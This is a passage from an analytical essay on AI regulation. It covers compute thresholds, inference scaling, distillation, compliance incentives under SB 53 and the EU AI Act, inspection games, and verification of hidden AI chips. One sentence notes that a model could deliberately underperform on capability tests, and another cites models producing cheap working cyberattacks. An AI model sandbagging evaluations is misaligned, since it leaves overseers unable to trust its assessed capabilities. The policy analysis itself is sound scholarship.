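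Ord notes that many inference techniques reach a plateau beyond which more compute brings no improvement, and that raising the plateau takes research. The plateau has been rising quickly, however. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ord also notes that the gains are largest for work with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and for tasks that take people a long time. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) adds a reason why inference cannot fully replace training. Earlier language models wrote too poorly for repeated attempts to be worthwhile, so developers did better to train a stronger model. In the paper's model of reasoning, accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute.

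Cost is another limit, because the user pays for the additional inference with every task. If a model needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Ord expects this to slow the spread of new abilities, and thinks the early threat would be someone using a very large multiple of the usual inference on a few important tasks. MIRI's author thinks the cost provides little protection, citing a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic in the comments replies that tasks this cheap are not yet catastrophic, and that cost still matters for the hardest tasks models can do.

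In distillation, a developer transfers capability from a large model, the teacher, to a smaller one, the student, by training the student to imitate the teacher. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of the earlier language model BERT with about 3 percent of BERT's training compute. Estimates of a student's training compute usually leave out the teacher's, which is much larger. If a reported model of 10^27 FLOP could be distilled at the same ratio, the student would need 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the American threshold.

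Distillation cannot take a student model to a level that no teacher model has reached. If the threshold covers the teacher, the authority has a chance to learn of the capability before copies appear, though it may not learn who has them.

Ansari notes that a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent when software gives it tools and a memory, and that the capability then lies in the software as much as in the model. Adding this software does not change the model's training compute, so the stronger and weaker systems fall on the same side of a training-compute threshold.

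### The case against thresholds and the case for a first filter

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not reliably mean more risk. Training compute also does not reflect how people use a model after training.

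Heim and Koessler accept that training compute tracks capability only loosely, but they argue that a compute threshold should only select models for a closer look, and that tests of what a model can do should then determine most of the safeguards. American environmental regulators similarly check the concentration of a contaminant before ordering a full risk assessment. The alternatives also have weaknesses as a first filter. Developers can test capabilities only once a model exists, and could make it underperform on purpose. A measure called effective compute would adjust for algorithmic progress, but researchers disagree on how to calculate it and outsiders would struggle to verify it.

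This defence works better for false alarms than for dangerous models that fall below the threshold. If a harmless model exceeds the EU threshold, its provider can present evidence that it poses no systemic risk and be released from the additional duties. But regulators may never examine a dangerous model below the threshold. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models on other grounds, such as the number of users. California's SB 53 defines frontier models by training compute alone.

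Some evidence since 2025 supports Hooker. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. On the scale built by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about one year's progress at the frontier. Using their average value of a, closing that gap through compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute (e^(0.56/0.168)), although this estimate ranges from 16 to over 100 depending on which Llama family's value is used. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5 also performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

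The GPT-5 comparison also casts doubt on Heim and Koessler's prediction that improvements after pre-training would not let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. The 28-fold gain is about one and a half orders of magnitude, though some of it may come from better pre-training.

Other findings support Heim and Koessler. The steady relationship between compute and capability within the Llama and Qwen families suggests that compute still matters a great deal when methods are equal. Heim and Koessler also expected any weakening of the link to be gradual. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and attribute much of the later progress to reasoning models. Even so, a forecast made in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

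Hooker's objection is therefore strongest against a threshold close to the frontier, where a fivefold difference in efficiency can make the model trained with less compute the more capable one. A threshold set at a hundredth of the compute of the largest runs would fail in this way only if a model trained with that little compute matched them at about the same time, and none of these comparisons shows that. The objection applies more strongly to the American threshold than to the European one, because the American threshold is closer to the frontier.

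### Gradual erosion and changes of method

If algorithms improve at a steady rate, a legislature can compensate by setting the threshold lower. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, setting the threshold ten times lower keeps it effective for another 1/log10(g) years. For a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today, a threshold that has to work for two years could be as high as 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP if g is 3, 2.8 × 10^25 if g is 6, 3.9 × 10^24 if g is 16 and 2.8 × 10^23 if g is 60. The last figure is not far above 10^23, a level that at least 324 models had probably passed by 2025. A low enough threshold can therefore work even when algorithms improve quickly, but the authority may have to oversee hundreds of harmless models.

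A sudden improvement uses up margin all at once. If a new technique cuts the compute requirement by a factor s, the threshold works for

t = log10(C/(s × u × T)) / log10(g)

years. In the example, a tenfold improvement leaves no time at all. Epoch AI's newsletter puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on tests of science and mathematics. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about one order of magnitude for future improvements after pre-training, which is the entire margin in the example and leaves nothing for ordinary progress.

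A change of method is different because a capability may no longer have a fixed training compute requirement on which to base the threshold. Under Ord's rule, a capability that needs C at normal inference needs only C/v^0.7 when the user uses v times as much inference. The user chooses v after training and can change it for each task. The requirement stops falling only when inference reaches the plateau. If models can make use of 100 times the normal inference, the requirement falls 25-fold, and if they can use 10,000 times, it falls about 630-fold. A legislature that set its threshold low enough for the second case would have to lower it again when research raised the plateau. The low threshold would also cover many models that cannot make use of long reasoning. Ord considers a lower threshold just for models trained to reason at length, but notes that this would make the regulation more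 complicated and its boundaries less clear.

Regulators would need to know which kind of change they are facing. Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scale could reveal a sudden acceleration. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations without any acceleration. Even if an alarm were correct, regulators could not tell from it whether developers had trained larger models, found better algorithms or spent more on inference, because the scale contains no information about compute. To find out, they would need the training compute totals, which SB 53 does not require developers to disclose.

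## Whether developers have reason to comply

Even a threshold at the right level fails if developers decide not to report. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that offenders weigh what they gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the training of AI models, and it applies at least as well to the companies that build them. One test of a regime is whether a developer that cares only about its own expected profit would still report. Many developers might comply out of principle, but a regime that depends on this has one more assumption that could be wrong.

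### The compliance condition

Let G be what a developer gains by not reporting, for example by saving staff time, releasing a model earlier or keeping a secret from rivals. P is the detection probability, the chance that the authority finds the violation and punishes it. F is the fine, and L stands for other losses that follow discovery, such as legal costs and lost customers. Compared with reporting, a developer that stays silent gains G for certain and loses F + L with probability P. Its expected profit from silence is

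G − P × (F + L),

so it reports if G < P × (F + L). The critical detection probability is the value of P at which the two sides are equal:

P* = G/(F + L).

If G is larger than F + L, then P* exceeds 100 percent, and no amount of checking is enough.

Small errors matter most near P*. If P* is 30 percent and the authority catches 31 percent of violations, a profit-maximizing developer always reports, but a budget cut that lowers the rate to 29 percent would make it stop entirely. Across an industry, the change is more gradual when developers have different gains, because each has its own P*. But only a few companies train the largest models, and if their gains are similar, they may all stop reporting at about the same detection rate.

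The formula assumes that a developer keeps its gain after discovery. If the authority can take the gain away, expected profit becomes (1 − P) × G − P × (F + L), and P* falls to G/(G + F + L). For a gain of $0.9 million, a fine of $1 million and no other losses, that lowers P* from 90 to 47 percent.

### A fixed cap and a share of turnover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer risks this penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its catastrophic risks, or breaks its own safety framework.

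*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The table applies both rules to invented gains and assumes no other losses.

| Case | Fine | Gain from not reporting | Critical detection probability |
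|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.9 million | 90% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $1.1 million | No probability is enough |
| SB 53, five violations discovered together | $5 million | $0.9 million | 18% |
| AI Act, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | €20 million | 3.3% |
| AI Act, same company, a tenth of the maximum | €60 million | €20 million | 33% |
| AI Act, turnover of €200 million | €15 million | €20 million | No probability is enough |

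Under California's rule, errors of less than 3 percent in the estimates of both the gain and the detection probability are enough to make silence profitable in the first case, where the Attorney General is expected to catch 95 percent of violations. In the fourth case, where the expected detection probability is 10 percent, both estimates could be wrong by almost 50 percent without changing whether silence is profitable.

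The figures use maximum fines, and actual fines may be much lower. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. In California, the total fine depends heavily on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. A developer that hides a model for a year might miss one transparency report and four quarterly summaries of internal risks. Counting these as five violations has the same effect on P* as raising the cap fivefold.

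Small companies are a weak point of both laws. The €15 million figure applies to any provider with turnover below €500 million, including a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold little. SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only developers with revenue above $500 million. For the other developers, F is zero, so only L can deter violations.

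A fixed cap also deters less as the industry grows. Suppose the gain is a constant share of revenue, revenue triples every year, and the gain today is $0.3 million. P* is then 30 percent, but the gain exceeds $1 million after about 13 months. A fine based on turnover grows with the company, but it lags because it is based on the preceding year's turnover. If the European company's turnover tripled to €20 billion this year, the maximum fine would be only €200 million and P* would be 10 percent.

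A bill analysis from the California Legislature shows that legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under discussion. At $10 million, P* in the first case would be 9 percent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier bill capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a training run that cost $200 million, the first fine could have reached $20 million, which would lower P* to 4.5 percent.

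The size of the gain from noncompliance depends on the duty. SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, so skipping the report saves little more than the work of writing it. Skipping safety tests promised in the developer's framework could save weeks. If a new model brings in $500 million a year, each day of delay costs about $1.4 million, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. Deterrence in California may therefore depend mainly on L. If discovery would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, P* for a gain of $0.9 million is under 2 percent. But legislators do not set L, and customers may not care about a missing document.

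### When the authority also decides how much to inspect

The compliance condition treats P as fixed. In practice, an authority chooses how much to inspect, and it may inspect less when it expects to find little. The inspection game models this situation. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) presents the game with criminals and police, but it applies equally well to developers and a regulator.

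An inspection costs the authority k, and catching a violation is worth r to it. Every inspection of a violator succeeds. If developers violate with probability x, inspecting is worthwhile when x × r > k. If the authority inspects with probability y, violating is worthwhile when G > y × F. No pair of fixed choices is stable. When developers always comply, the authority stops inspecting, and then violating pays. When developers always violate, the authority always inspects, and then complying pays. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides are indifferent and randomize:

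x = k/r and y = G/F.

The violation rate does not depend on the developer's gain from a violation or on the fine. Suppose that an inspection costs $50,000, a discovery is worth $500,000 to the authority, the gain is $0.9 million and the fine is $1 million. Developers then violate 10 percent of the time and the authority inspects 90 percent of the time. Raising the fine to $10 million at first makes violations unprofitable. The authority then finds fewer of them and cuts back inspections until violating is just worthwhile again. Inspections settle at 9 percent and violations return to 10 percent.

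The political scientist Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about crime and concluded that, under a wide variety of conditions, harsher penalties have no effect on offending at equilibrium. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", because each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. Higher fines are still useful in this game because they let the authority achieve the same violation rate with a tenth of the inspections.

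The result holds only if the fine exceeds the gain from a violation and a discovery is worth more (r) than an inspection costs (k). If the fine is below the gain, everyone violates, so raising it above the gain cuts violations from 100 percent to k/r. California's $1 million cap could be above or below the gain, and if it is below, the paradox gives no reason to leave it there.

The value of a discovery must also not depend on the fine. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the inspector receives the fine. If an authority cared only about that money, r would equal F, and in the example a tenfold fine would reduce violations from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) makes a related objection for tax evasion, calling Tsebelis's result misleading because the players' payoffs are not independent. *Inspection and crime prevention* also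 allows an inspection to miss a violation. If an inspection catches a violator with probability λ, the equilibrium violation rate in the example becomes x = k/(λr), so halving the accuracy of inspections doubles violations to 20 percent. Any further cost of needless inspections, such as a dispute with an innocent company, also raises violations. Agarwal and colleagues' model includes such a cost, and at $100,000 per needless inspection its formula gives a violation rate of 25 percent.

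Finally, neither side in the example can commit in advance. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an authority that announces its audit probabilities first and keeps to them, as a benefits agency might when checking claims. In their model, raising penalties or lowering the cost of audits can only help the authority and society. If the authority in the example committed to an inspection rate of 91 percent, or just over 9 percent with the tenfold fine, no profit-maximizing developer would violate. The authority would then have to keep inspecting without ever finding a violation, which is hard to defend when budgets are tight.

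Ishikawa and Fontanari assume that players imitate whoever is doing better instead of calculating their best strategy. In very large populations, violations and inspections rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and high fines make it likely that violations disappear. Fines barely above the gain from violating also suppress violations, but intermediate fines carry the greatest risk that everyone ends up violating. When inspectors are very scarce, the fine has no effect. If violations start out rare, inspectors soon stop inspecting, and violations then take over.

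These results are hard to apply to AI companies. The simulation has many inspectors who copy each other, whereas a few dozen AI developers face one authority with a budget and a strategy. Violations can also disappear permanently in the simulation, but only because no violators are left to imitate. A real company can think of hiding a training run without seeing another company do it.

Evidence from outside AI gives some reason to doubt that higher fines are enough. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports that many field studies failed to find that higher punishment reduces crime. There may be a simpler explanation for this than strategic inspection. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which people acting as judges were less likely to punish a suspected wrongdoer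 when fines were high and the evidence was uncertain. If F rises and P falls for this reason, their product may hardly change. The evidence in disputes over training compute could easily be uncertain, since two careful methods of counting often disagree.

### Regulators with their own incentives

An authority may also delegate inspections to someone whose interests differ from its own. Several theoretical models examine this and other ways regulation can fail. Their results follow from assumptions, not from observations of how AI developers and regulators behave.

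*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies have to hire a private regulator licensed by the government. Each regulator first decides whether to pay for high-quality evaluation, which detects unsafe development with some probability. Without it, the regulator detects nothing. The companies see this choice before deciding how safely to work. They compete to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that neglects safety works faster, but it risks a disaster and has to slow down if a regulator catches it.

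Good detection deters only if the rate is high enough, and a simplified version of the model shows how high. Suppose that safety measures cost nothing except time, that an unsafe company always beats a safe one unless caught, and that a caught company drops out. Two safe companies each have half a chance of the prize. Against a safe rival, an unsafe company wins with probability 1 − P, finishes s times faster and keeps the prize with probability p, the chance that no disaster occurs. Since payoffs are averaged over the length of the race, cutting corners doesn't pay if

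p × (1 − P) × s < 1/2.

With a 10 percent risk of disaster and a 50 percent speed advantage, P has to be above 63 percent. If unsafe companies are twice as fast, P has to be above 72 percent. Both thresholds are far above the 3.3 percent in the European example, because a company that is caught pays no fine. It only loses the prize, and working safely would have given it just an even chance of winning that.

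Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A bounty rewards them only for catching unsafe companies. A regulator good enough to deter every company would catch nobody and earn nothing, so it has no reason to invest in quality. Under what the paper calls vigilant incentives, the government pays regulators unless it finds that they missed something they should have caught. In the model, high-quality evaluation costs a regulator one unit of profit. If the government pays g per company and discovers a low-quality regulator's failure with probability v, high quality is worthwhile when v × g > 1. With a payment of two units, the government must discover more than half of such failures, so the regime still depends on a critical detection probability, now for regulators instead of developers. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs a strong monitoring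 capacity of its own. They also warn that generous payments can lead to regulation that slows companies down when the risks are low.

*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* shows that, in law enforcement generally, the number of violations an inspector detects is a poor measure of the inspector's work. A low number can mean that few people broke the rules or that the inspector hardly looked. An authority that sees only this number may be unable to insist on intensive monitoring. In the paper's model, a higher expected punishment can make this problem worse and reduce deterrence.

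Developers also have to guess how capable an authority is. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is functioning or can do only a few audits. A functioning inspector can try harder, but an audit still may not take place. Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector lacks capacity. After enough such periods, a strategic firm breaks the rules even if the inspector is functioning and doing all it can.

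An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. A firm thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its inspector lacks capacity. An inspector without capacity audits in 10 percent of periods, and a functioning one at full effort audits in 50 percent. The firm therefore initially expects an audit with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 42 percent. Each period without an audit multiplies the odds that the inspector lacks capacity by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After three such periods, the firm thinks there is a 59 percent chance that the inspector lacks capacity, and it expects an audit with probability 26 percent. If audits detect 90 percent of violations, the firm's estimate of the detection probability has fallen from 38 to 24 percent, although the inspector has not changed. A firm whose P* is 25 percent would now violate if it considered only the current period.

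In Lukyanov's model, a detected violation ends the relationship, so a patient firm may comply for much longer to protect its future profits. An audit that finds nothing also interrupts the process, since it shows that the inspector can act. Routine fines like California's do not fit the assumption that detection ends the relationship. The general mechanism is still plausible for AI regulation, because most of the authorities are new and developers have little experience to judge them by.

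### Standards that can lower safety

The weak regimes discussed so far only fail to deter. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak standard can make a product less safe than no standard would, even though everyone complies. One company builds a general-purpose model and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A second company, the specialist, adapts the model for a particular use and can add more safety. They share the revenue, which in the simplest version rises with the safety of the final product.

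Suppose that revenue is 4 per unit of safety, that the first company and the specialist split it evenly, and that each pays the square of the safety it adds. Laufer and colleagues usually let the companies bargain over the split, but a fixed one simplifies the arithmetic. Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the final safety is 2 and each earns 3. Suppose a law then requires the specialist to reach 1.6. If the first company adds nothing, the specialist has to reach 1.6 by itself, and the first company earns 3.2 instead of 3. The first company therefore stops investing. The specialist's profit falls to 0.64, which is still better than leaving the market, and the product's safety drops from 2 to 1.6.

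A requirement of 1.4 would do no harm, because the first company would earn only 2.8 by investing nothing. A requirement of 2.1 would raise safety to 2.1. Requirements between 1.5 and 2, just below the level that companies would reach without the law, would be harmful. Legislators can set a harmful requirement by mistake. If revenue were 4.8 per unit of safety, 20 percent more than they assumed, the companies would reach 2.4 without the law, and the requirement of 2.1 would reduce safety.

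The effect occurs when only the specialist is regulated. If the law in the example also required the first company to add at least one unit, safety would return to 2. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off than without regulation. Compute thresholds impose duties on the developers of general-purpose models, so the effect is mainly a concern for laws that regulate only the use of AI. The model also assumes that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply, which may not be true of real regimes.

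A different problem arises when a regulator cannot look inside models and judges them by test results. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a rule can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market while still giving every compliant one a reason to enter. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers licences under which a provider's earnings depend on how its model performs in tests. The rule works if non-compliant providers expect to earn no more than the fee under any licence, and compliant providers expect to earn more than the fee under at least one.

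Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the non-compliant test distributions form a credal set, meaning a set that is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so a provider exactly at the limit fails. Convexity means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. A rule that requires more than 80 percent accuracy on each of two tasks violates convexity. Under this rule, a model that scores 98 and 70 percent fails, and so does one that scores 70 and 98. But a provider that answers each query with one of the two, chosen with equal probability, averages 84 percent on both tasks and passes without improving either model.

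The regulator cannot solve this by designing better licences. The expected earnings from a mixture of two models are the average of what each is expected to earn, so if neither can earn more than the fee, the mixture can't either, even though the rule counts it as compliant. The regulator therefore has to let in some non-compliant providers or keep out some compliant ones. Rules that require a model to pass every item on a checklist typically have this defect, even if each item would be enforceable by itself. The theorem assumes that providers act on expected profit. It covers rules about test results, so it does not apply to a simple count of training compute, but it would apply to capability tests used as a second filter after the compute threshold.

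### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers also make voluntary commitments, and whether they keep these can depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

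A simple calculation shows why a lead matters. Let a be what a developer gains by pausing when all its rivals pause too, for example because a disaster becomes less likely. Let b be what it loses by pausing when at least one rival continues. If Q is the probability that all rivals pause, pausing is worthwhile when

Q > b/(a + b).

With an invented gain a of $100 million and loss b of $300 million, Q has to be above 75 percent for a developer to pause. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of pausing, Q is 90 percent with one rival, 81 percent with two and 73 percent with three, so the developer would not pause with three rivals. A developer with a large lead loses less by waiting. If b is only $30 million, Q has to be above just 23 percent, and the developer would pause even with eight such rivals. But a competitor can erase that lead by releasing a better model, and the developer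 then loses its reason to pause. If a is negative, because the developer would rather continue even when all the others stop, no value of Q makes its promise to pause credible.

California's SB 53 gives some promises legal force, since a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined. But the developer may change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that finds a promise too expensive can therefore avoid the fine, whatever its size, by revising the promise instead of breaking it. A promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead is also hard to enforce, because the Attorney General would have to show that the company had that lead.

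A law that required all developers to pause would remove the exception for companies without a lead, but each developer's decision would still depend on how likely its rivals were to obey. Q would then depend on whether the probability of detecting each rival was above that rival's own P*, including for any rival that trained on chips the authority did not know about.

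## How much undeclared computing could be missed

If a company or government trains a model on chips that the authority doesn't know about, it may have almost no chance of being caught, and then no fine will deter it. The problem is worse for treaties than for domestic laws, because a country that limits its own AI development wants to know that its rivals are doing the same. Proposed treaties tend to assume that the parties can account for nearly all large-scale computing.

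*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Inspectors have to account for everything that known data centres do and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

Checking how a data centre uses its chips leaves little room for error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could keep a register of what its chips do, let inspectors check the entries, and then show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If inspectors can explain 99 percent of this, the other 1 percent is still more than the European threshold of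 10^25 FLOP.

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend looking for hidden sites by tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. They expect secret data centres to be difficult to detect, whereas the supply chain for AI chips has few companies in it. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists computing power among the most promising starting points for verification.

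If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, the remaining uncertainty concerns the chips that already exist. A subtraction limits how many of these could be hidden:

chips hidden ≤ chips produced − chips traced.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) applies this to data from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, the most that a hidden cluster could contain. The figures are probably in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives the world's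 total computing power as about 20 million H100s.

The subtraction gives 4.5 million, or 22 percent of the total. Reducing this to a million depends on a judgement about what further research would find, and Koopmanschap and Barten call the result rough. The amount deliberately hidden could be far smaller, because many chips without a known owner are probably doing ordinary work for companies that never announced buying them.

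However, knowing who bought a chip does not reveal where it is or whether the buyer still has it. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public data, gives locations for only 15 percent of the world's AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which also relied on public data, covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the total. Inspectors with access to sales records and buildings should be able to locate a much larger share.

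The limit is also sensitive to small errors because it is the difference between two large numbers. If factories made 1 percent more chips than Epoch AI estimates, and nobody could trace the extra chips, the limit of one million would grow by 20 percent. If they made 5 percent more, it would double. The elasticity with respect to chip production is therefore about 20, compared with less than one for every input in the worked example.

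### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have used the same kind of subtraction for decades. At plants that process uranium or plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the operator's accounts for a fixed period and works out the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely exactly zero, even when nobody has taken anything, because operators can't measure powders and liquids perfectly and some material stays in the pipes. Inspectors therefore ask whether the MUF is larger than measurement error would explain.

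This test is weak in a large plant. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and its yearly balance has a standard error of 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only when it reaches about 260 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs. The IAEA therefore supplements the accounts with seals, cameras and inspections.

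Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because they are separate objects that an inspector can count exactly. But the nuclear formula ends with a closing stock that inspectors can check at the plant, whereas the figure of 15.7 million chips comes from research into who owns them, and nobody has visited the sites to count them all.

A count at the sites can differ from the purchase records. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. By the nuclear formula, about 50,000 processors are unaccounted for. This does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them went to China.

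### The last 1.5 percent

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, is more optimistic about what governments could achieve. In July 2026 it published Plan A, in which the United States and China take joint control of the chip supply and move existing chips to data centres that both can inspect. The project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan. Most of the chips are in enormous data centres, and the governments could trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

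The agreement's security depends more on the share of chips that stays hidden than on the share inspectors find. If the governments locate 97.5 percent of chips instead of their target of 98.5 percent, the hidden stock is two-thirds larger. With 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the world, it grows from about 303,000 to 505,000.

Alexander's essay applies the 1.5 percent to all existing chips in one passage and to China's chips in another. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5 percent of that is 30,000, a tenth of the figure for all existing chips.

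A larger hidden stock of chips does less harm if its owner's algorithms improve quickly. By the project's estimate, a government that secretly trained AI on the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose it needs exactly ten years to accumulate a fixed amount of computation. If its algorithms never improve, two-thirds more chips shorten this to six years. If better algorithms triple each chip's productivity every year, the government does most of its effective work near the end, and the additional chips save less than six months.

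In the second case, an error in the rate of efficiency growth matters more than an error in the chip count. If efficiency grew fourfold a year instead of threefold, the ten years would shrink to about eight, even if inspectors had located exactly 98.5 percent of the chips.

### Chips smuggled into China

American export controls offer a rough test of how well an authority can account for chips when buyers have a reason to evade it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to remain hidden.

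The two shares are not directly comparable. Selling these chips is legal within China, so American authorities have had to enforce the controls without the help that Plan A would require from both governments. Some of the smuggled chips may also be in large data centres that China would declare under a treaty. Still, the estimate shows that large numbers of chips can leave a monitored supply chain.

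Public allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch AI has to assume what share of smuggling is detected. Its median estimate of about 25 percent is influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10 percent as at 80 percent.

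Two cases, Megaspeed and one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, make up about 90 percent of the computing power in the list of alleged diversions, so a single undiscovered case of that size would be a large part of the total. Trade records have revealed much smaller flows. C4ADS (2026), a research organization in Washington, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, while American prosecutors accuse the Supermicro employees of diverting chips worth $2.5 billion.

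Epoch AI made a second estimate from the Chinese side of the trade by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The similarity is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates are not independent. They share five cases and rely heavily on reporting by journalists, so both may miss the same operations.

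### Facility size and detection

A government can also search for hidden data centres directly, using satellite images, aircraft or electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty enforcement into monitoring known sites, controlling new chips and finding hidden capacity. They conclude that, as the facilities that matter get smaller, finding hidden capacity is the first of the three to become unworkable.

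The table summarizes their findings for sites that nobody has tried to conceal. The last column adds how long each site would take to perform 10^26 FLOP at the speed used earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Detection from outside | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Reliable | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly reliable, mainly by satellite | 9.5 months |
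| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Difficult, because the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Infeasible, because the site has no distinctive features | 79 years |

A site too small to detect is also too slow to reach 10^26 FLOP in a useful time. But a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month, which makes the lower thresholds in some proposed treaties harder to enforce. Better algorithms also make enforcement harder. With an efficiency rate of 3, a capability that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take 1,000 in about two years, so inspectors would have to find sites of the size in the third row of the table instead of the second.

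Detection is less certain when an owner conceals a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

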